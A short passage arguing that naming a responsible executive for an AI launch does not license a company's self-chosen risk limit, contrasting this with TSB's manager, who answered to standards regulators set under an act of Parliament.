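Naming a responsible person makes them answerable for a launch, but it doesn't give them the right to endanger the public. TSB's manager had to meet standards that regulators had set under an act of Parliament. If an AI company chose its own risk limit, its named executive could obey that limit and still expose millions of people to a risk that nobody with authority over their safety had approved.
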